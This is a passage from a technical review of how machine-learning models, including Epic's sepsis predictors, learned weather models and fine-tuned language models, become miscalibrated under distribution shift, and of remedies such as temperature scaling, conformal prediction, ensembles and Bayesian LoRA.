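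In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that each health system trains on its own patients. This makes the training data more relevant to the hospital but not necessarily broader. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. That should usually be enough to make local data more useful than data pooled from elsewhere, though the number of sepsis cases matters more than the number of encounters.

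*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92, with the second doing better at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the second version's AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. Epic cited this study in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, saying that the meta-analysis had mostly covered its first-generation models. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025.

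It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic changed several things at once. The second version uses a large set of decision trees instead of logistic regression, and it learned to predict sepsis as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria instead of by billing codes. All four health systems trained it locally, so Wong, Currey and colleagues could not tell how well it would have performed without local training. Testing the same version with and without local training on the same patients would show what difference local training makes.

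Dutta and colleagues' study, also of the second version, has the same limitation. Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters from 2023. The researchers tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024. Clinicians did not see the scores, so alerts could not influence who received treatment. The AUROC of 0.89 for Sepsis-3 was slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic found at the three systems where it developed this version.

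At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of all patients and caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, a median of 3.4 hours before the patient met the criteria. Of the flagged patients, 11.4% had sepsis, so clinicians would have had to check almost nine patients to find each case, about as many as with the first version in Michigan. But sepsis was rarer here, affecting 2.9% of patients, so the alerts were more informative. Flagged patients were nearly four times as likely to have sepsis as the average patient, whereas those flagged by the first version in Michigan were not quite twice as likely.

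Dutta and colleagues report no drop in performance for Sepsis-3 when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. When they instead stopped at the first order for lactate, a blood test used to assess suspected sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The model's second version may therefore depend less on clinicians' suspicions than the first, but this analysis doesn't rule out some dependence.

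Sepsis was harder to predict in sicker patients even with local training data. The AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, although the training data for all three settings came from Mass General Brigham's own patients. A low AUROC at a hospital with sicker patients can therefore reflect a harder task, and isn't by itself evidence that the training data came from the wrong place.

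### Scores that are not probabilities

The second version ranks patients much better than the first, but Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 still doesn't mean a 60% risk. After dividing the scores by 100, they found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. That would be low for a common outcome, but only 2.9% of these patients had sepsis, so giving every patient a risk of zero would have produced a lower ECE of 0.029.

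For each of four health systems, Wong, Currey and colleagues found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Patients at or above the threshold who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If the scores were calibrated percentages, at least 37% of the Emory patients who reached a score of 37 should have had sepsis, but only 25% did. The share with sepsis was also below the threshold score at the other three systems, though only slightly in Michigan. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and one of the two largest gaps, so a locally trained model can rank patients well by risk and still overstate how likely those it ranks highest are to have sepsis.

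## Weather models on storms missing from their training record

Researchers can test the effect of missing training data more cleanly in weather forecasting than in hospitals, which differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference made a sepsis model fail. They can delete chosen storms from a weather model's training data, retrain it and see which forecasts get worse. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how most learned weather models are trained. A neural network receives the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment, including temperatures, winds and pressures, and learns to predict the state 6 to 24 hours later. Its examples come from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. For longer forecasts, the network takes its own prediction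 as the next input and repeats the step.

Some models give a single forecast, such as a temperature of 38 °C, and others give probabilities, such as a 20% chance of a new record. Only the probabilities can be overconfident, because a single forecast, even when it is wrong, includes no estimate of how likely it is to be right.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They trained FourCastNet, which makes single forecasts in six-hour steps, on ERA5 reanalysis data from 1979–2015.

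Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The researchers removed from the training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly every moment with a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also made a control set by removing a random quarter while keeping the strong cyclones. Two other sets each lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean. They trained five networks on each set, from different random starting weights. They then tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5 and had pressures below 970 hPa in ERA5.

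| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, sparing strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Many western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

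For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts per training set, using five networks and 51 slightly different starting states. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full or control data reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first, then staying above 980 hPa for the rest of the five days. When these networks started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted weakening. Their predictions moved back towards values like those in the training data, whereas some classifiers give more extreme outputs as inputs move away from the training data.

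The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so the missing range of inputs can explain the failure but having fewer examples can't. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms.

If a forecaster had treated the share of the 255 forecasts that reached Category 5 as a probability, the networks trained without strong cyclones would have given Lee a 0% chance of reaching it. But Sun and colleagues did not design these forecasts to give probabilities. They had shrunk the differences between starting states to a tenth of their original size, which probably made the forecasts agree too closely.

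### Learning from another ocean

The networks trained without strong cyclones from one ocean did much better there than the networks trained without any strong cyclones. The first group predicted that every test storm would intensify, and on three of the 13 western Pacific storms it did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Overall it did worse than the full-data networks, perhaps because its training data included fewer strong cyclones.

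Examples from elsewhere helped only when they showed the same kind of storm. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, and these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy mainly from the heat released when water vapour condenses, while storms at higher latitudes get it from temperature contrasts between air masses, so low pressure goes with different wind patterns in the two. Strong tropical cyclones in two oceans work in much the same way, so combining them doesn't create the kind of conflict that arises when two hospitals define a disease differently.

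The experiment covered one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation because those models are trained in a similar way, but they did not test this.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model that generated many storms beyond its training range. Its developers had withheld from training 96 cases with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. This test was easier than the cyclone test because storms just short of the cut-off stayed in the training data and the developers instructed the model to generate extreme storms.

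A network that can generate such events may also get their frequency wrong. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 years of weather from a simplified climate model, then compared its heat waves with those in 50,000 years simulated by the same climate model. The network gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur about once a decade, although its training data should have contained about ten of them. But it was good at identifying which of the climate model's simulations were heading for a heat wave. The researchers used it to decide which simulations to duplicate and which to stop, and obtained accurate frequencies with only 400 simulations running at a time. The network ranked simulations well even though its own probabilities were wrong, much like the sepsis models that rank patients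 well but give inaccurate risks.

### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm of rain, about a year and a half's worth, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In the ERA5 reanalysis, rainfall averaged over a 100-kilometre square around the city was 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for that square in the training data of two machine-learning models, GraphCast and FuXi, was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 mm, while FuXi's forecast stayed below 33 mm.

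*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a model could forecast such an event. It could extrapolate from weaker events of the same kind in the same region, or it could learn from similar events, at least as strong, in other regions, which the paper calls translocation.

The evidence favours translocation for GraphCast, meaning that it applied what it learned from storms in other regions to Dubai. The researchers searched the training data for storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere and found many with as much rain or more. The northward flow of moisture was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere. The researchers also found that GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai depended mostly on nearby conditions in the input, but conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the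 eastern Pacific had some influence, so the network could have used what it learned elsewhere.

None of this proves that GraphCast needed the storms from elsewhere. Proving it would require retraining the model without them, which the researchers considered too expensive. FuXi's forecast also shows that similar storms in the training data aren't always enough. GraphCast did poorly on the heaviest rainfall from this type of storm in 2020–2023 (12-hour totals above 90 mm), and the researchers found no evidence that it could extrapolate.

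### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A local record may therefore be familiar to a model trained on the whole world, as *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out. This complicates the largest comparison of single forecasts, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). That paper counted a 2020 value as a record if it went beyond every ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heat wave could produce many heat records.

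The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models mostly had smaller errors across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time. The learned models also forecast too few records, and the further a value went beyond the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate.

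Two later studies dispute that interpretation. Single-forecast models usually learn by minimising squared error, which pushes them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is an 80% chance of 38 °C and a 20% chance of 43 °C, the average is 39 °C. If the record is 41 °C, a model that always gave this forecast would never predict a record, although one would occur a fifth of the time, and its forecast would then be 4 °C too low. HRES simulates one possible outcome, so it sometimes predicts 43 °C. The learned model's errors on records would be larger than those of HRES even if the learned model had learned the correct probabilities.

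The results for temperature records also depend on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues mainly judged the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) judged all the models' two-day forecasts for 2020 against each reference in turn. The learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when judged against ERA5, but HRES did better when judged against ECMWF's analysis. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with that analysis, even when they used versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to ECMWF's operational data. HRES had smaller errors on wind records with either reference, so the evidence of a weakness in the learned models is stronger for wind than for temperature.

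### Probabilities of record heat

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, often about 50, each showing one possible outcome. If 10 of 50 members exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with GenCast and FGN, two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, on heat records over land in 2022.

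| Ensemble | Records observed for each one forecast, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member, at different lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| GenCast | About 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The physics-based ensemble was overconfident. Its members' forecasts were too similar, and records occurred about one and a half times as often as its probabilities implied. The learned ensembles were close to calibrated, and their Brier scores for records three days ahead were 21% and 24% better. The advantage was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because each forecast covers a grid cell and a station measures one point.

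Forecast and observed frequencies can match overall even when a model makes errors in different situations, because those errors can cancel out. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that FGN also scored better than the physics-based ensemble when forecasting heat records two days ahead, but about 99% of its advantage came from cases where no record occurred. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better on the records that did occur.

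Heat exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations in only 28 cases, and several of these may belong to the same heat wave. FGN's probabilities implied 0.68 times as many cases as occurred, compared with 2.5 times for a small version of GenCast and 8.3 times for the physics-based ensemble. Part of the physics-based ensemble's excess may come from using ERA5 as the reference, because the ensemble's climate differs from ERA5's.

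### Forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones

Cyclones are harder to study than heat records because there are far fewer of them. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast, FGN and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 178 cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, up to 15 days ahead. For storms with enough matching forecasts to compare, the table shows how often each model's ensemble gave the storm's true position a higher probability density than ECMWF's ensemble did.

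| Model | Storms compared | Better than the physics-based ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106 from 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast | 106 from 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 41 from 2025 | 78% |
| FGN | 41 from 2025 | About 90% |

In 2025, GenCast and FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. However, they underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error in peak wind stayed below 10%. The relationship between wind and pressure was realistic in the learned forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis.

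These results count against the general claim that learned models do worse than physics-based ones on extreme weather. They don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because the newer models' training data included strong cyclones. The networks in that experiment, trained without strong cyclones, also predicted the paths of Category 5 storms well. They could not forecast the storms' intensity, which is still the newer models' main weakness. None of these studies removed strong cyclones from a probabilistic weather model's training data, so they don't show what probability such a model would give to a storm far stronger than any in that data.

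### Whether the spread matched the error

Chalumeau and colleagues checked the spread of the ensembles by ranking the true wind speed among the members' forecasts. With 49 members there are 50 possible ranks, and each should occur 2% of the time if the ensemble is calibrated. If the lowest or highest rank occurs more often, meaning the true speed falls outside all the forecasts too frequently, the spread is too small.

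GenCast and FGN were both overconfident about the strongest wind at each location during the 2025 forecasts, as the actual wind fell outside the range of their ensemble members too often. It was above all the members more often than below them, because the forecast winds were also too weak. The physics-based ensemble had too much spread. This is the reverse of the result for record heat, so a learned ensemble that is calibrated for one kind of extreme can still be overconfident about another. All three ensembles were close to calibrated at long lead times, but most of the storms had faded by then.

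An ensemble's spread also depends on how its forecasts are made to differ. In a physics-based model, tiny differences between starting states grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two (the butterfly effect). Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the learned models they trained on reanalysis lacked this rapid growth, although larger differences grew at similar rates in both kinds of model. An ensemble of such learned models would therefore have too little spread if it relied only on tiny changes to the starting state. GenCast and FGN create variety in other ways, so this may not explain their overconfidence about wind.

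Making the differences grow faster can also reduce accuracy. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time came much closer to reproducing the butterfly effect than the version that advances 24 hours at a time, but its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

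## Correcting and detecting misplaced confidence

Some remedies for misplaced confidence need labelled cases from the place where people will use the model, some need only unlabelled inputs from there, and others need no local data. Each relies on an assumption that drift, a change in the inputs after training, can make false.

### A temperature that stops working

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about X-rays, and each answer has a raw score of 4, which the sigmoid turns into a confidence of 0.98. On 1,000 labelled calibration patients, 88% of the answers are right. The correct temperature makes σ(4/T) equal to 0.88:

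T = 4 / ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2.0

Of those patients, 900 were adults, for whom the model was right 90% of the time, and 100 were children, for whom it was right 70% of the time. A children's hospital then starts using the model. Accuracy falls to 70%, but the raw scores are still 4 and T is still 2, so the model still gives a confidence of 0.88. The temperature should have been

T = 4 / ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 4.7

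Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* that temperature scaling assumes probabilities calibrated on the original population will also work on the new one. With enough labelled cases from the children's hospital, its staff could refit T. This would correct the average confidence whatever had caused the change, even a new definition of the disease. But the new temperature would be wrong for adults, because it would give 0.70 confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time.

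### Reweighting old cases to match new inputs

The children's hospital may have plenty of X-rays but few confirmed diagnoses. Importance weighting uses the unlabelled X-rays to make the old labelled cases represent the new population. Each old case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common input x is in the old population and q(x) is how common it is in the new one. Here an adult's weight is 0/0.9 = 0 and a child's is 1/0.1 = 10. Only the 100 children count, the weighted accuracy is 70%, and refitting gives a temperature of 4.7 without any labels from the new hospital.

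*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work. The relation between inputs and labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input in the new population. If the hospitals defined the disease differently, the weights would be the same but the temperature would be wrong. If the calibration set had no children, a child's weight would be undefined (1/0), and there would be no labelled children to apply it to.

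Nobody knows p(x) and q(x) for real X-rays, so developers often estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from each population and gives an image a 90% probability of coming from the new population, the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. But a classifier as accurate as Zech and colleagues' network for identifying hospital systems would give nearly all the old images weights close to zero, so the new temperature would depend on a few images with very large weights. This could happen even if the patients were medically alike, because scanners and image processing differ.

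Salvador and colleagues distort labelled calibration images at several strengths and fit a temperature to each distorted set, which avoids estimating weights. They use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to the model's average confidence on the new images. This assumes that equal average confidence means equal accuracy. The method worked well in their tests, but Su and colleagues' network lost much less confidence on unfamiliar kinds of animal and object than on degraded pictures, for the same loss of accuracy. Matching on confidence would therefore select too mild a distortion for the unfamiliar kinds, and the temperature would be too low. A second version, which fits one temperature to all the distorted sets, needs no images from the new population and worked about as well.

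### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual method gives each calibration case an error score, for example 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. With 99 calibration cases, the cut-off for 90% is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new input includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a picture probabilities of 62.9% for big cat, 23.1% for dog and 14.0% for bear, the set is big cat and dog.

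The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

with α = 0.1 for 90%. It holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. It does require the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case's error score then has the same chance of falling at each of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the cut-off.

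Drift violates this assumption. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 92% of adults and 72% of children, for an average of 90% across the calibration population. At the children's hospital, they would contain the right answer for 72% of patients.

A weighted version uses w(x) to give some calibration scores more influence on the cut-off. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the theorem behind it, which Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019. With the correct weights, coverage returns to 90%, provided that the calibration population includes every kind of input in the new one. But *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the weights still have to be estimated. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains that ordinary methods overestimate them where the new population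 has many cases and the old data have few or none. It recommends capping the weights and aiming for slightly more coverage than necessary.

Even correct weights restore coverage only on average. According to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), they don't guarantee it for each kind of input, so the sets could work well for teenagers and badly for infants.

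*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) reverses conformal prediction. The user fixes the number of answers in each set, and the method estimates how often the right one will be missing. Where the calibration and test data barely overlapped, the estimates were 21% to 87% too low. If an estimate were 87% too low, a true miss rate of 20% would appear as 2.6%.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

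A deep ensemble is a group of networks that differ in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Averaging their predictions usually improves calibration, and disagreement between them can be a sign that a prediction is unreliable. If one network gives a 99% probability of disease and another gives 1%, the average is 50%. The average is also 50% if both networks give 50%, but then there is no disagreement, and each prediction is uncertain on its own. More training data might settle the disagreement in the first case, while the uncertainty in the second may be unavoidable.

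Ensembles need no data from the new population, but they detect errors there only if their networks disagree on the cases they get wrong. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found such disagreement in forecasts of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. In climate simulations, disagreement was a reliable sign of growing errors as global warming changed the ocean and winds.

A shortcut can make every network in an ensemble wrong in the same way. If they all depend mostly on the scanner mark from the earlier example, they could all be about 96% confident that a patient with a shadow on the lung but no mark is healthy. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that similar networks give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Epistemic uncertainty estimation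 methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) shows this on simulated data, where the ensemble's predictions were systematically biased but disagreement among its networks stayed low.

Disagreement among ensemble members also reflects only the randomness of training. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that, across a range of tasks, this randomness caused more variation than drawing a different sample of training data. That supports using ensembles when the sample is small. It is less reassuring when all the data come from one source, such as a single hospital, because a different sample of that hospital's patients still leaves out patients from other hospitals.

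Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are especially likely to agree. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) reports that their solutions tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. But in Roschewitz and colleagues' image study, averages of fine-tuned foundation models had the best calibration, so some diversity evidently remains.

### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong and abstains on the 100 it is least confident about. If 60 of those would have been wrong, accuracy on the remaining 900 rises from 80% to 84.4%. If only 10 would have been wrong, accuracy falls to 78.9%, below the 80% expected from abstaining at random.

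Abstention therefore needs wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones, but it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Lehmann and colleagues tested this on satellite images by removing the least-confident 10% of predictions. As the shift became more severe, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero, and the most overconfident models lost accuracy. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that abstention also deteriorated on distorted photographs and on cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital, falling further short of what a perfect ranking of the cases would achieve as the shift grew.

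Alternatively, a model can abstain when an input looks unfamiliar, however confident it is. This assumes that unfamiliar inputs are the ones the model gets wrong, but *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), a study of identifying radio transmitters by their signals, notes that unfamiliarity is not the same as error. A model may correctly read an X-ray from a new scanner yet misread a familiar-looking one that shows an ambiguous shadow.

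*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection in Fetal Ultrasound* (2025) compared two sources of uncertainty estimates for a classifier that identified which anatomical plane a scan showed. Some estimates came from networks trained on that same task, and others from networks trained to identify the scanner. The scanner networks were better at detecting unfamiliar images, especially when image characteristics had changed. But when the researchers used the estimates to decide when the main classifier should abstain, the plane networks generally gave better results on images with those same changes.

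### Averaging over plausible adapters

A common way to reduce overconfidence in language models is to average a model's predictions over plausible values of its weights, as Kristiadi and colleagues did for image networks. Doing this for billions of weights would take too much computation, so researchers usually restrict it to an adapter, a small set of weights added during fine-tuning.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

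new weights = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r sets how thin B and A are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 weights, the only ones that fine-tuning changes.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA. It fine-tunes the adapter normally, then treats its weights as uncertain, using a normal distribution centred on the fine-tuned values. The covariance is

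Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F measures how strongly the training data constrain the weights, and λ sets how far a weight could plausibly vary without any data. For a single weight with λ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.1 if F is 99, and 1 if F is 0. The method draws many sets of raw scores from this distribution, applies the softmax to each and averages the probabilities. It assumes that the data leave the relevant weights uncertain. If a shortcut fits the training examples as well as the real pattern does, a normal distribution centred on the shortcut may give the real pattern almost no probability.

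*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) learns the distribution over weights during training instead of adding it afterwards. It rewards fit to the training data and penalises distributions that move too far from a starting assumption about the weights. Training took about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and inference took 2.8 times the compute when averaging four samples.

They compared the methods on Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the science questions in OpenBookQA. Each cell gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE).

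| Test questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (home) | 77.7%, 9.8% | 77.7%, 7.2% | 78.1%, 3.5% | 81.6%, 5.7% |
| Other science, easy | 77.7%, 15.8% | 76.7%, 6.3% | 78.5%, 3.1% | 78.9%, 5.2% |
| Other science, hard | 67.9%, 22.2% | 68.0%, 9.4% | 69.2%, 5.5% | 69.5%, 8.1% |
| Computer science | 42.0%, 34.2% | 43.5%, 16.4% | 45.1%, 14.5% | 46.3%, 11.1% |
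| Engineering | 41.2%, 38.4% | 44.4%, 16.1% | 39.1%, 12.8% | 37.5%, 20.4% |
| Law | 37.4%, 35.2% | 37.4%, 22.7% | 37.3%, 23.9% | 37.9%, 16.5% |
| Health | 48.3%, 34.2% | 47.7%, 17.4% | 49.1%, 17.6% | 50.6%, 12.9% |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE in-domain and on the other science questions. Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest on three of the four more distant subjects, but on engineering it was less accurate and worse calibrated than temperature scaling. Across those four subjects, the average ECE was 35.5% for ordinary LoRA, 18.2% for temperature scaling, 17.2% for Laplace-LoRA and 15.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, therefore achieved most of the improvement, but ECE stayed above 10% for every method on every distant subject.

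The comparison with ordinary LoRA is less reliable because the ordinary LoRA figures seem to come from two different stages of training. The home results match those Yang, Robeyns and colleagues published for one stage, while the results under shift match those for another, at which the home ECE was 16.1%. Lin and colleagues also used label smoothing, which lowers confidence by itself. If the earlier models did not use it, label smoothing may explain some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage.

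Ordinary fine-tuning settings can matter as much as the choice of method. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and tested it on the law questions. Their ordinary LoRA model had an ECE of 15.2%, lower than any method in the table, but it was also less accurate, at 34.4%. In their tests, ensembles of five adapters barely changed calibration on questions like those in the training data but detected unfamiliar questions better than their other methods, so an ensemble can still be useful as a warning.

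### Keeping the uncertainty of early training

Fine-tuning can keep raising confidence after accuracy has stopped improving, so another approach is to preserve the probabilities from before that happens. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, an October 2026 paper, train a model until roughly the point where its ECE on a validation set is lowest, then save a copy. They continue training with two added penalties:

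loss = cross-entropy + α × KL(early copy, model) + β × KL(prototypes, model)

The first penalty discourages the model from moving far from the early copy's probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to prevent forgetting. The second penalty uses prototypes, which are averages of the early copy's internal features for each answer category, with more weight given to examples the copy handled well. The method converts each training example's similarity to the prototypes into probabilities and penalises the model for departing from those probabilities. An example that lies between two categories therefore gets a less confident target.

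The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are the easy and hard science questions from the previous comparison.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ECE, ordinary → anchored | Accuracy, ordinary → anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge | 17.2% → 3.6% | 81.3% → 80.9% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 6.5% → 1.7% | 92.8% → 92.7% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | 18.3% → 9.3% | 79.8% → 77.6% |
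| ARC-Easy | SciQ (science) | 6.7% → 2.5% | 92.4% → 92.2% |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 25.4% → 12.5% | 72.1% → 73.1% |

The results depended on when the copy was saved. When Xie and colleagues used a later copy with higher accuracy but worse calibration, the ECE on ARC-Easy was 6.6%, no better than after ordinary training. On ARC-Challenge, it was 9.7%, compared with 3.6% using the earlier copy.

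Anchoring roughly halved the ECE on ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA after training on easier questions, but left it far above the 1.7% measured on questions like those used in training. The penalties apply only to training examples, and the validation set shows only when calibration is best on similar data. The method therefore relies on caution learned on familiar inputs carrying over to unfamiliar ones. On images, anchoring raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs by an average of only 1.3 percentage points over ordinary training. The main comparisons left out temperature scaling, so they don't show how much anchoring adds to it.

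### Confidence probes trained on one dataset or two

A developer can leave the language model unchanged and train a separate predictor of its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a model's internal activations on a question how likely the model is to answer correctly. They measured the model's true rate of correct answers by having it answer each question 100 times, then scored each probe by the mean squared difference between its estimate and that rate. This is a kind of Brier score, but a perfect probe would score about zero even on questions the model gets right only half the time.

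Each probe was trained on TriviaQA (factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), or both. SimpleQA has harder factual questions, MATH and AIME have harder mathematics, and MMLU and GPQA are general exams. The table gives scores for the language models Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, in that order, and lower scores are better.

| Test | TriviaQA probe | GSM8K probe | Mixed probe |
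|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.040, 0.059, 0.089 | 0.604, 0.518, 0.863 | 0.040, 0.061, 0.071 |
| MATH | 0.155, 0.127, 0.028 | 0.050, 0.068, 0.040 | 0.055, 0.138, 0.055 |
| AIME | 0.132, 0.108, 0.151 | 0.162, 0.157, 0.125 | 0.113, 0.095, 0.118 |
| MMLU | 0.121, 0.126, 0.107 | 0.114, 0.112, 0.133 | 0.130, 0.142, 0.082 |
| GPQA | 0.123, 0.137, 0.151 | 0.164, 0.160, 0.227 | 0.114, 0.168, 0.126 |

Yang, Wu and colleagues conclude that mixing training data from two fields generally helped on new datasets from those fields, but not consistently on general exams. The benefit on related tasks was uneven. For all three models, the mixed probe was best on AIME but worse than the GSM8K probe on MATH. On MMLU and GPQA, mixing helped gpt-oss-20b and hurt Qwen3-8B. The mixed training set may also have had twice as many questions, which could partly explain its advantages.

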